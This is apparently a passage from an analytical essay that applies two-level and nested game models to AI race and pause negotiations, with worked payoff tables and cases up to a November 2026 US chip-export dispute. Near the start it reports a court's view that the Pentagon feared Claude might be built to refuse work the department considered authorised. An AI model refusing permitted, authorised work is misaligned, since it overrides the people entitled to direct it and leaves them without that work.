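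The force of a threat also depends partly on the courts. If judges would cancel a loss of 6 half the time, the developer's expected loss is 3. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled the designation unlawful. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon could still bar Anthropic's products from defence work, though the ruling did not exclude them from the rest of the federal government.

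The punishment seems to have hurt the government too. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. The government also continued to discuss using the company's newer Mythos model. The California judge concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On that account, the designation was a punishment meant to influence behaviour, which would explain why officials carried out a threat that also hurt the government. The appeals court majority instead accepted that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. If so, the department was a customer rejecting a supplier it did not trust, and a model of competing offers and threats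 adds little.

### AI systems with several principals

AI researchers have mostly studied multiple principals in a different setting, where one AI system acts for several people. *Servant of Many Masters* (Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, 2017) shows that when a machine serves two people with different beliefs, an efficient plan gives more weight over time to the person whose beliefs predict events better. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger and colleagues, 2020) examines how people might mislead a shared robot about what they want to get more help from it.

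These papers are about how to design a system that treats its users well. To predict whether a developer will race, we need to know what its investors, customers and regulators can offer or threaten. The developer may give no weight to people who can do neither. Formal work on AI races has rarely used common agency to make this kind of prediction.

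## Linking the domestic and international games

A developer answers to several principals at once. A national leader is in a similar position, because a single decision has to satisfy both a foreign rival and people at home. Political scientists model this in two main ways. Two-level games suit cases where someone at home can reject an international agreement, so domestic politics limits which agreements are possible. Nested games suit cases where nobody can reject the agreement but it would hurt the leader elsewhere, for example in an election. Domestic politics then changes how much each option is worth to the leader.

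### Agreements that need approval at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) developed the two-level game from the Bonn summit of 1978. At the summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to end price controls on domestic oil. A minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, let foreigners appear to push him into a stimulus he privately favoured. Putnam argues that the summit would have failed without these minorities, and that they very probably needed it to win at home.

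He divides such negotiations into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, people on each side accept or reject it as it stands, since any amendment would reopen the talks. Ratification can be informal, as when a labour union cooperates with an austerity programme that would otherwise collapse. A pause in AI development might similarly need the consent of the developers whose laboratories inspectors would visit. The ratifiers are therefore a country's veto players, and an agreement is possible only if it lies in both countries' win sets.

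Suppose states A and B negotiate an enforceable agreement to pause. In the baseline game, a mutual pause is worth 5 to each state, or 10 in total. The agreement can divide this total unequally, for example by letting one state keep more chips. If the talks fail, both states race. Both negotiators have C = 30 and value a mutual race at −2. Nash's bargaining solution gives each negotiator 5.

Now suppose A's legislature has to approve the agreement. The legislature's decisive member has C = 0 and believes that A wins 70% of races that don't end in catastrophe. This member values a mutual race at 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6 and rejects any agreement that gives A less. B's negotiator would rather accept 4.4 than race for −2, so the split moves to 5.6–4.4. A's negotiator gains 0.6 from the need for this member's approval, despite not sharing the member's views.

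The American economist Thomas Schelling described this advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions may get a better deal, but also risks getting no deal. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. Putnam's examples include the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, when the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

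### When the constraint changes the deal

A ratifier helps the negotiator only by ruling out the deal the negotiators would otherwise have made. All the ratifiers in the next table have C = 0.

| A's ratifier believes A wins | B's ratifier believes B wins | Smallest acceptable shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No ratifier | 4.8 for A | 5–5 |
| 70% | No ratifier | 5.6 for A | 5.6–4.4 |
| 90% | No ratifier | 7.2 for A | 7.2–2.8 |
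| 70% | 50% | 5.6 for A, 4.0 for B | 5.6–4.4 |
| 80% | 50% | 6.4 for A, 4.0 for B | No agreement |
| 70% | 70% | 5.6 for A, 5.6 for B | No agreement |

The ratifier who demands 4.8 makes no difference because the 5–5 split already satisfies that demand. The constraint also weakens quickly as fear of catastrophe grows. A ratifier who believes A wins 70% of races demands more than 5 only if their C is below 3. At C = 10, the value for the most hawkish baseline faction, the demand falls to 3.6.

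If both ratifiers expect to win 70% of races, their demands total 11.2, and no division of 10 can satisfy both. At least one of them is wrong, since their chances of winning cannot total 140%. Both negotiators want an agreement, but each gets −2 instead of 5. A model with one player per state and C = 30 would predict a deal. The talks could still succeed if evidence about the states' relative capabilities lowered both estimates to 62.5% or less.

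Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader cannot deliver on a promise because ratification has failed. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. In voluntary defection, the leader chooses to cheat. In the baseline game, a leader with C = 30 is tempted to cheat on an equal pause because racing alone is worth 6 and the pause is worth 5. Inspections and penalties can deter that leader, but they don't help when a leader cannot win a vote. A rival may struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, especially since a cheating leader can blame the legislature.

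A divided legislature sometimes makes agreement easier. In an example adapted from Putnam, 45% of members would accept only a treaty on laboratory inspections, 45% would accept only a treaty on chip limits, and 10% would accept either. Either treaty could pass, with support from 55% of members. If instead 90% would accept only inspections, the chip treaty would fail and the negotiator would have less to offer.

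The leader's own preferences matter too, because a leader can refuse to present an agreement that would pass. Putnam cites evidence that about 80% of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations. Britain and France would also have accepted those reservations, but President Woodrow Wilson would not.

Putnam warns against solving the domestic game first and then using its result in the international one, because foreign pressure can change opinions at home and an international agreement can offer something that no domestic decision could. In the baseline game, for example, the two hawkish factions vote down a unilateral pause but would accept an agreement under which the rival also paused.

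### Uncertainty, hawkish legislatures and constraints on both sides

Putnam presented the two-level game as a metaphor and hoped that others would formalise it. The formal models that followed support the conjecture only under certain conditions.

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, separates uncertainty about the other country from uncertainty about one's own. If negotiators are uncertain only about each other, domestic constraints do not endanger ratification and may or may not give negotiators more bargaining power. Ratification can fail if information about domestic politics is incomplete, although the constrained negotiator may still expect to do better than without the constraint.

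For example, suppose B can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. A's ratifier has a 90% chance of accepting 5.6 and a 10% chance of insisting on 6.4, and neither negotiator knows which it will be. Offering 6.4 guarantees B 3.6. Offering 5.6 gives B an expected payoff of 0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.76, so B offers 5.6 and the negotiation fails 10% of the time. A's negotiator expects 4.84. Without a ratifier, B would have kept the whole 10, because A's negotiator would have accepted a share of zero rather than race.

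*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff 1997) models an executive who needs a legislature's approval for a trade agreement. Without elections, a hawkish (here, protectionist) legislature helps the executive extract concessions only if it is not too hawkish. Similarly, when B needs at least 4, A benefits from a ratifier who demands 5.6 but not from one who demands 6.4. With elections, the executive can't perfectly predict the legislature's preferences. Greater division between the executive and legislature then makes ratification more likely to fail and, contrary to the conjecture, weakens the executive's influence over the foreign country.

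Although constraints can be useful, leaders may not want to create them. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, examines when a negotiator would give someone else a veto. A negotiator will not do so if their preferences are too far from the veto holder's and the foreign country is unsure what the negotiator wants. In the example, A's negotiator gains 0.6 if the ratifier shifts the split but loses 7 if the talks collapse, so giving the ratifier a veto is worthwhile only if the chance of collapse is below about 8%.

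Most early models put domestic constraints on only one side, but *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) constrains both. If one negotiator faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. The ratifiers with 70% and 50% estimates in the table produce this result. But when information is incomplete, the outcome can be the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. Knowing that a rival's legislature is hawkish is therefore not enough to predict who will gain.

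Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, objects that most of these models assume ratifiers treat every offer as final. Under that assumption, ratifiers matter only if they prefer the status quo to the deal the negotiators would otherwise reach. A ratifier with C = 90, who values a mutual race at −14, would accept any share of the 10 as a final offer, and so would seem irrelevant. But a rejection often reopens the talks. This ratifier might reject a pause with weak inspections, expecting stronger ones next time, so doves as well as hawks could strengthen a negotiator.

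In Humphreys's model, where everyone finds the status quo costly, a ratifier helps the negotiator in a wide range of cases. The exceptions occur when the negotiators are very impatient and the benefits are hard to divide. The effect also disappears if each player cares only about its own private share. That is unlikely in a dispute over AI safety, because everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe. The negotiator does best with a ratifier who agrees on issues that unite the two negotiators and disagrees on issues that divide them. If both governments want inspections but disagree about chip limits, A's negotiator benefits most from a ratifier who also wants inspections but disagrees with the negotiator about chip limits.

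### Evidence from trade and arms control

The clearest support comes from trade. Meunier and her co-authors argue that the European Union often succeeds in trade negotiations with the United States because its unusual institutions restrict what its negotiators can concede. However, the EU's large market could also explain some of these successes, and a failed trade negotiation usually does far less harm than an arms race.

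Arms control is a closer parallel. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) accepts that hawkish presidents have an easier time getting treaties ratified than dovish ones, but finds that dovish presidents can get around this disadvantage, for instance by making deals with other political elites. In 2010, President Obama won Senate approval for the New START nuclear treaty after promising about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities. A dovish president who wanted an AI treaty might similarly offer hawkish senators money for military AI, which would reduce the treaty's benefit.

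Other studies challenge broader claims about domestic institutions. Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, revisits an argument that two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy do, and finds that the result depends on the decision-makers' preferences. The existence of a ratifier alone does not determine the result. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, uses archival research on the Vietnam War talks to challenge Putnam's account of how leaders balance the two levels.

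The conjecture also requires the rival to recognise the constraint. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries. He also cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that decision-makers rarely tried to assess an opponent's internal politics and did badly when they tried. If the rival does not believe that a genuine constraint exists, negotiations may collapse instead of producing a concession.

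### Choices that look mistaken in one arena

Many decisions about AI never face a ratification vote, but a leader who can start or stop a government programme alone still has to think about the next election. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models this kind of constraint. If voters choose the candidate they expect to do better in future, hawks may reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases may accept worse deals than doves would. One possible reason is that voters have less need for a tough bargainer once a dispute is settled.

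Tsebelis (1990), in *Nested Games and Rationality*, gives a general method for such cases. When an actor seems to choose badly, Tsebelis assumes that the observer has probably missed part of the game. Either the actor is playing in several arenas while the observer watches only one, or the actor is trying to change the rules and so has options the observer has not considered.

His opening case is Finland's presidential election of 1956, in which 300 electors voted in up to two rounds. The 56 Communist electors preferred the agrarian Urho Kekkonen, but in the first round 42 of them voted for the Socialist, Karl-August Fagerholm, whom they intensely disliked.

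| Candidate | First round if the Communists had voted sincerely | Actual first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kekkonen (agrarian) | 144 | 102 | 151 |
| Fagerholm (Socialist) | 72 | 114 | 149 |
| Paasikivi (conservative) | 84 | 84 | Eliminated |

Kekkonen could beat Fagerholm in the second round but would have lost to Juho Kusti Paasikivi. The Communists therefore used their votes to eliminate Paasikivi, and Kekkonen won by two votes.

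The Socialists could have stopped this by withdrawing Fagerholm and letting Paasikivi face Kekkonen. Tsebelis argues that they didn't because of a second arena, their own party, where the leaders would have had to explain to activists and voters why they were abandoning a successful candidate. The Communist leaders had no candidate of their own to abandon, and their party expected members to obey its decisions. The Communists could therefore benefit from a kind of manoeuvre that would have done the Socialists more harm than good.

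Suppose a leader with C = 90 has sole control over whether a state races. The race gain is −5, so the leader should pause regardless of what the rival does. But pausing would look weak, and the electoral damage to the leader would be 6 on the same scale.

| Leader's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | −14 |
| Pause, without the election | 5 | −9 |
| Pause, with an electoral cost of 6 | −1 | −15 |
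| Pause, with a cost of 2 for a joint pause and 6 for pausing alone | 3 | −15 |

With the electoral penalty of 6, racing is better by 1 in either case. If the rival's leader is in the same position, both leaders will race even though they dread a catastrophe.

The last row shows what happens if voters punish a pause less when the rival joins it. The leader then wants to pause if the rival pauses and race if the rival races. If both leaders face these penalties from voters, they are in a coordination game, and an agreement could move them from racing to pausing without changing anyone's fear of catastrophe.

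A contest over the rules, Tsebelis's second source of apparent error, could explain why such a leader gives up power. If an independent agency could order the pause and voters blamed the leader only half as much, the electoral penalty would fall to 3 and a pause would be worth 2 more than racing. Someone watching only the race might not see why a dovish leader gave up control of the programme.

An electoral penalty and a ratifier can have similar effects on a negotiation but leave the leader with different payoffs. If A's leader in the two-negotiator example with C = 30 could sign an agreement alone, but would lose 2 in the next election for doing so, Nash's solution would give A 6 and B 4. A gets more than it did with the ratifier who demanded 5.6, but its leader keeps 4 after the electoral loss. A leader therefore gains from making the rival believe there is an electoral penalty, but loses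 if the penalty is real.

### Measuring the other arenas beforehand

One objection is that an analyst can always invent another arena. If a dovish leader races, the analyst can say that votes, party rivals or prestige must have been worth more than 5. Tsebelis's argument is open to this objection because no single choice could refute his claim that, if actors are rational and well informed, only nested games can explain choices that look suboptimal.

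A testable explanation needs measurements that do not come from the choice itself. Before looking at the decision, the analyst should record:

- which other arenas the leader is in, using election dates, term limits and party rules
- what each option would gain or lose the leader there, using earlier polls or the results of similar decisions
- how much the leader cares about that arena relative to the race, judged from past behaviour
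- which rules the leader could change, and at what cost

The model then makes a testable prediction. In the example, it predicts that the leader will pause if the electoral cost is below 5 and race if it is above 5. It also predicts that a leader with the same C who cannot stand again, and does not care who succeeds them, will pause. If both leaders race, the election does not explain the decision.

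In French elections, parties in a coalition are supposed to pass their voters to the coalition's strongest candidate in the second round, but sometimes they don't. Tsebelis argues that whether they cooperate depends on the balance of strength between the coalitions, and between the partners within each coalition, in a given constituency. An analyst can measure that balance from the first-round results, before the second round. The Finnish explanation is weaker in this respect because it uses the kind of party the Socialist leaders led to infer what they stood to lose, without measuring how activists would have reacted.

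Tsebelis also sets aside the possibility that the actor made a mistake, because people who recognise their mistakes presumably correct them. This argument is more convincing for parties that contest many elections than for a government deciding whether to race towards a technology that could cause a catastrophe before the government can learn from its first mistake. Analysts of AI policy should therefore keep error as a competing explanation.

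### Governments and companies in linked regulatory games

Companies also connect decisions in different countries. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a local game within each jurisdiction and a global game among several governments and companies. In the local game, the government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and if they evade, the government decides whether to step up enforcement or tolerate it. A company can also leave the market.

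The result depends on what each side expects the other to do later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a market is worth 10 to each company and the fine for evasion is 11. Stopping the harm from one company's product is worth 4 to the government, and passing the law costs it 1.

| Company | Its cost of complying | Government's cost of enforcing the law against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
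| Domestic developer | 3 | 2 | Complies, keeping 7 |
| Foreign developer with no local office | 3 | 5 | Evades, keeping 10, and the government tolerates it |
| Developer that would have to rebuild its model | 12 | 2 | Leaves the market |

The foreign developer evades the law because it foresees that the government would lose more from enforcement than it would gain. If stopping the harm were worth only 1 to the government, enforcement would never be worthwhile, and a government that foresaw this would not regulate. Lancieri and colleagues' model has four local outcomes: no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal.

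The global game also has four possible outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, or they may harmonise their rules. One large jurisdiction may set the standard for everyone (the Brussels effect). Finally, countries may insist on such different rules that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

Companies' costs help determine which outcome occurs. Suppose a developer sells in a strict market and a lax one, and making a separate version for the lax market costs 2. The developer sells the strict version everywhere if doing so would lose it only 1 in the lax market, but makes two versions if it would lose 4. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them as an example of the Brussels effect. They doubt that the EU's AI Act will have the same influence, partly because Meta and Apple have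 delayed or avoided releasing AI models in Europe.

They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules for matters such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where it clearly benefits them. Their evidence includes President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety measures, and the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They read both as signs that the United States was aligning its rules with its AI industry's commercial interests.

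The Senate then removed the moratorium. The local game lets companies capture a government but still treats that government as one player once it acts. Other governments that had relied on the game to predict American rules would have expected more freedom for developers than Congress was willing to grant. Adding a ratifier to each government would let the model represent this kind of failure.

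## Modelling hawks and doves whose interests cross borders

Factions can change a rival state's policy as well as their own state's. When a minister in one country promises to win the AI race at any cost, officials abroad who want to race gain a new argument, even without any contact with the minister. The baseline game cannot represent this because the race gain is 4 − C/10 whatever the rival does, so learning about a rival cannot change a player's choice.

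### Making the race gain depend on the rival

The next table varies only the risk of catastrophe if one state races alone, and shows the resulting race gain for the C = 30 faction. The risk if both states race stays at 20%.

| Risk from a lone racer | Race gain if the rival pauses | Race gain if the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3 | −0.5 | The opposite of the rival's |
| 10% (baseline) | +1 | +1 | Race |
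| 15% | −1 | +2.5 | The same as the rival's |

At 15%, one player's racing gives the other more reason to race, because the second racer adds only five percentage points of risk. Economists call actions strategic complements when one player's aggression raises the other's gain from aggression. At 5%, it lowers that gain, so the actions are strategic substitutes.

The altered game uses the 15% figure.

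| Faction | Race gain if the rival pauses | Race gain if the rival races | Both pause | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10 | +2 | +3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| C = 30 | −1 | +2.5 | 5 | −2 |
| C = 90 | −10 | −0.5 | 5 | −14 |

The C = 10 faction is still a hawk and the C = 90 faction still a dove, whatever the rival does. The C = 30 faction is a dove if the rival pauses and a hawk if the rival races. If this faction thinks the rival will race with probability p, its expected gain from racing is −1 + 3.5p. It therefore races once p exceeds about 29%, so a hawk can start the race by convincing it that p is above that threshold.

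Suppose each state has a 60% chance of being governed by its C = 30 faction, a 20% chance by its hawks and a 20% chance by its doves. If the two C = 30 factions expect each other to pause, each sees a 20% chance that the rival state will race, and both pause. Now suppose the hawks in state A raise their chance of power to 30%, taking the ten points from A's C = 30 faction. B's C = 30 faction then sees at least a 30% chance that A will race, so it races, which raises B's total chance of racing to 80%. A's C = 30 faction responds by racing too. The hawks' ten-point gain in one state has raised the chance of racing from 20% to 80% in both. B's hawks are more likely to get their policy, though they have not contacted A's hawks or persuaded anyone at home.

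The hawks may not have wanted a mutual race. The C = 10 faction gets 5 if both states pause and only 2 if both race, so it would deliberately provoke a mutual race only if racing brought it something else worth more than 3, such as a larger budget. A modeller should look for such a stake before assuming that a faction provoked a race deliberately, because a hawk who is only trying to win an argument at home could also start one by accident.

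Doves can help each other in three ways:

- **Restraint.** Suppose A's C = 30 faction puts the chance of a rival race at 35% and is about to race. If B's doves get a large training run cancelled where A can see it, and the estimate drops to 15%, A pauses.
- **Shared information.** Inspections can lower the estimate directly. Evidence about the technology can also help. If scientists showed that two racers create a 30% risk instead of 20%, the C = 30 faction would lose 1 by racing against either kind of rival, and foreign hawks could no longer provoke it.
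- **Joint proposals.** As in the baseline game, a joint pause can win over hawks who reject a unilateral one, though it may still need ratification at home.

### Provoking a conflict with words

Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, show how an extremist can start a conflict just by talking. The leaders of two countries, A and B, choose at the same time between a hawkish and a dovish action. Acting hawkishly costs a leader c, which only that leader's own side knows. It brings a benefit of μ if the opponent is dovish. A leader who acts dovishly against a hawkish opponent loses d. If the opponent acts hawkishly with probability p, the gain from acting hawkishly is

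μ − c + (d − μ)p

Actions are complements if d is larger than μ, and substitutes if μ is larger. When they are complements, a leader whose cost is below μ always acts hawkishly, one whose cost is above d never does, and one whose cost is between the two copies the opponent.

An extremist in country A knows A's cost and sends one public message before the leaders choose. Everyone knows what the extremist wants. A hawkish extremist wants A to act hawkishly and a dovish one wants A to act dovishly, but both want B to act dovishly.

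With complements, a hawkish extremist's message influences B even though the extremist's aims are obvious. The extremist provokes B only when A is wavering, meaning that A would act dovishly if left alone but hawkishly if B seemed threatening. With any other type of A, a provocation would make B more hostile without changing what A does. B therefore takes a provocation as a sign that A is about to act hawkishly, and prepares to do the same. A foresees this and acts hawkishly.

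The next table shows a worked example with invented values, where μ is 2, d is 6 and each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10.

| | No extremist | Extremist provokes | Extremist stays quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | – | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that A acts hawkishly | 33% | 100% | 38% |
| Chance that B acts hawkishly | 33% | 60% | 35% |

Even the extremist's silence makes conflict more likely, because B infers from it that A is not one of the waverers, who would otherwise have acted dovishly. The overall chance that both leaders act dovishly falls from 44% to 36%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of leader in both countries is worse off, including the most hawkish ones in A, who now face a more hawkish opponent.

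A dovish extremist has no such power when actions are complements. Someone who wants both leaders to be dovish would always send the calming message, so the message would convey no information. In the altered race game, speeches alone would therefore not be enough, and doves would need observable restraint, evidence or a binding proposal.

The roles reverse when actions are substitutes. A dovish extremist on A's side then holds the equivalent of a peace rally when A would act hawkishly unless it feared a hawkish opponent. The rally leads B to expect A to back down, so B becomes more aggressive and A does back down. In the example, if μ is 6 and d is 2, the extremist lowers A's chance of acting hawkishly from 43% to 36% and raises B's from 43% to 46%.

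It is hard to tell which case applies to a real rivalry. Baliga and Sjöström cite research that found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had either no effect or a deterrent one. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) presents a later bargaining model in which actions are substitutes if conflict is very damaging or moving first brings little advantage. That model concerns a dispute over a resource, so it does not settle which case fits an AI race.

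Two provocateurs do not always cause more conflict than one. If B also has a provocateur, and that provocateur stays quiet, A learns that B is not wavering and is harder to frighten. In the example, adding the second provocateur lowers the chance of mutual peace only from 36% to 33%, and with other values it could raise that chance.

Leaders could try to agree to ignore provocations, but each would want the other to be dovish regardless of their own plans, so neither could trust the other's assurances. Ignoring a provocation can also make a leader look weak. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 American election partly because of the hostage crisis in Iran.

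### Whether hawks or doves can make peace

Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two states that have to learn over two periods whether they can cooperate, since neither knows the other's preferences at the start. Voters usually know less about a rival than their leaders do, and the best-known argument about such situations is that hawks can more easily win voters' support for cooperation. Doves like cooperation anyway, so voters learn little from their proposals about whether it is wise. Schultz adds that a hawkish party that turns to diplomacy also moves towards the political centre, where it may gain votes.

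Suppose a pause would be wise in half of all situations, and only the leader knows which situation holds.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a pause when it is wise | 60% | 100% |
| Proposes a pause when it is unwise | 5% | 60% |
| Voters' belief that a proposed pause is wise | 92% | 63% |
| Chance of a pause if voters must be 70% sure | 33% | 0% |
| Chance of a pause if voters have no say | 33% | 80% |

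The hawk is more convincing than the dove but proposes a pause less often. The dove does better where voters have no say, although 30 of the 80 percentage points come from pauses the country should have avoided.

Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that hawks should be best at making peace in democracies and doves in autocracies. This includes autocracies where a ruling elite can remove the leader, because such elites tend to know foreign affairs well and do not need a hawk's reassurance. In both of Goldfien's cases, a democratic hawk dealt with an autocratic dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Both pairs succeeded, so the cases show how this combination can work but not how often it fails.

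Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested the domestic half of the argument in a survey of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. They described a fictional president in 2027 during a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. They randomly assigned respondents to be told that he was a hawk or a dove, and that he had either withdrawn troops and cancelled exercises or left things as they were. Withdrawing raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If the reaction was friendly, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still lost approval.

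Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, concluded from a series of such experiments that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation. However, the 23-point advantage means only that hawks were penalized less than doves. Until the rival responded well, even a hawk would have done better by changing nothing.

Such penalties can give foreign hawks more influence. Suppose each ten points of disapproval lowers a leader's payoff in the race game by 1. The C = 90 leader then loses 3.5 in popularity by pausing, which raises the gain from racing against a racing rival from −0.5 to +3. A dove who would have paused whatever the rival did now races if the rival seems likely enough to race.

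Foreigners may prefer to deal with doves. In two surveys in 2021, researchers told about 4,600 Americans that a Russian leader had closed military bases in the Arctic. When the United States was stronger in the Arctic and Russia closed only one base, 46% wanted to close American bases in return if the leader was a dove, and 30% if he was a hawk. When Russia was still stronger after closing one base, fewer than 20% wanted to close American bases, whether the leader was a hawk or a dove. Closing more bases did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves.

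*Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a rival may also make concessions to keep a dove in office. In the altered game, a government with C = 30 gains 7 when a mutual race becomes a mutual pause. If giving up 1 kept the other side's doves in power, and this raised the chance of that change by 20 percentage points, the expected gain would be 1.4, more than the government gave up. A dovish leader with a hawkish opposition can therefore get better terms.

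### Scientists who met across the Cold War divide

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces the influence of scientists and doctors from both sides of the Cold War, many of whom met at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons from 1957. Thomas Risse-Kappen's *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994) argues that Western arms-control experts and European social democrats gave Gorbachev's advisers ideas such as "common security", the view that neither side could be safe unless the other was.

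These contacts involved both restraint and shared information. Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The following summer, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site to show that outsiders could monitor a ban. The doves had made restraint easier to verify, but the American government did not want a test ban and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

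Evangelista gives scientists more credit in the dispute over missile defence. The Soviet premier defended such systems in 1967, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them. Between those dates, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that defences would drive each side to build more missiles. In the 1980s, Soviet scientists with Western contacts argued against copying Reagan's planned missile shield because cheaper countermeasures would be enough. If these arguments were persuasive, they made American hawks less able to help Soviet hawks.

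It is difficult to show that the scientists caused these changes. Their networks were almost 30 years old when Gorbachev took office, yet the largest changes came after that, and he may have chosen advisers who already agreed with him. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that economic decline gave the Soviet Union good reason to retreat whatever its scientists said. The 1972 treaty suggests that not everything depended on Gorbachev, but cost and technical difficulty could explain it too. The best evidence would be documents showing that officials changed their position after hearing a foreign argument, while economic pressure stayed the same.

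Both authors also found that influence depended on domestic institutions. It was hard for foreign ideas to reach the top of the Soviet system, but a leader who accepted them could act quickly. The American government was easier to approach, but the same ideas had less effect on its policy. This fits Goldfien's view that an autocratic dove has more freedom to act.

### The chip dispute of November 2026

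In November 2026, American officials argued in public about chip exports to China while preparing for AI talks with Beijing. The dispute centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had wanted to blacklist the company for months but that "Commerce has the pen", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. The Commerce Department denies the exchange.

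On 16 November, days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, overseas data centres with customers in China must now identify the end users before they can get the chips. Exports to five countries, including Singapore, also need additional licences.

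| Official | Reported view on chips | Reported view on the AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Tighter controls | Keep the American lead; leads the safety talks with China |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Tighter controls | Not reported in this dispute |
| Howard Lutnick | Fewer restrictions, so that China depends on American technology | Keep the best chips at home |
| Donald Trump | Said he understood both sides | The United States must win, but carefully |

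The press called the officials who wanted tighter controls "China hawks", but, like the "AI hawks" in the dispute over the 2026 executive order, they are not necessarily hawks in the model's sense. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) describes two camps that disagreed about how to win: one wanted to deny China advanced chips, and the other wanted to make China dependent on them. Neither camp proposed slowing American AI development, so neither can represent the doves in the altered game. Bessent's two roles do not contradict each other. If the survey results apply to cabinet members, a known chip hawk may even find it easier to win domestic support for a safety agreement.

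A better approach is to model the chip dispute as its own game, in which Washington decides whether to tighten controls and Beijing decides whether to retaliate. Lutnick reportedly argued that new controls would start a trade war, which assumes that the actions are complements. The evidence is mixed. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that China promised "necessary measures" the day after the new rule. But Xi then gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, and the two governments pledged more cooperation on AI, though China might still retaliate later.

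Bessent doesn't fit the role of provocateur well. His television interview was a public message from an insider, but no report suggests that he wanted a hostile Chinese reaction, and he was about to negotiate with Chinese officials. He was more likely trying to influence people in Washington. The Jerusalem Post cites a report that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue more restrictions. If so, this was mainly a delegation problem. Trump's own comments that week suggest instead that he had not made up his mind. Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify to a Senate committee on 10 December (Financial Express, *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*), which could help to settle which account is right.

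The cross-border model is more useful for asking how Beijing interpreted the split. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports an economist's view that Chinese officials saw the divisions behind the new rule and therefore had reason to stay close to Trump. Suppose Beijing has C = 30 and expects the United States to race with 20% probability if Trump sets policy and 80% if the hawks do. If Beijing gives the hawks a 10% chance of setting policy, it estimates a 26% chance of an American race and pauses. If the new rule raises the hawks' chance to 20%, the estimate rises to 32% and Beijing races. Blaming one faction for the rule could have the opposite effect if Beijing concluded that Trump himself had not changed.

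The AI talks offered tools that doves could use. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. Shared tests could change both sides' estimates of the risk, and a warning channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither would reveal whether a laboratory was racing in secret.

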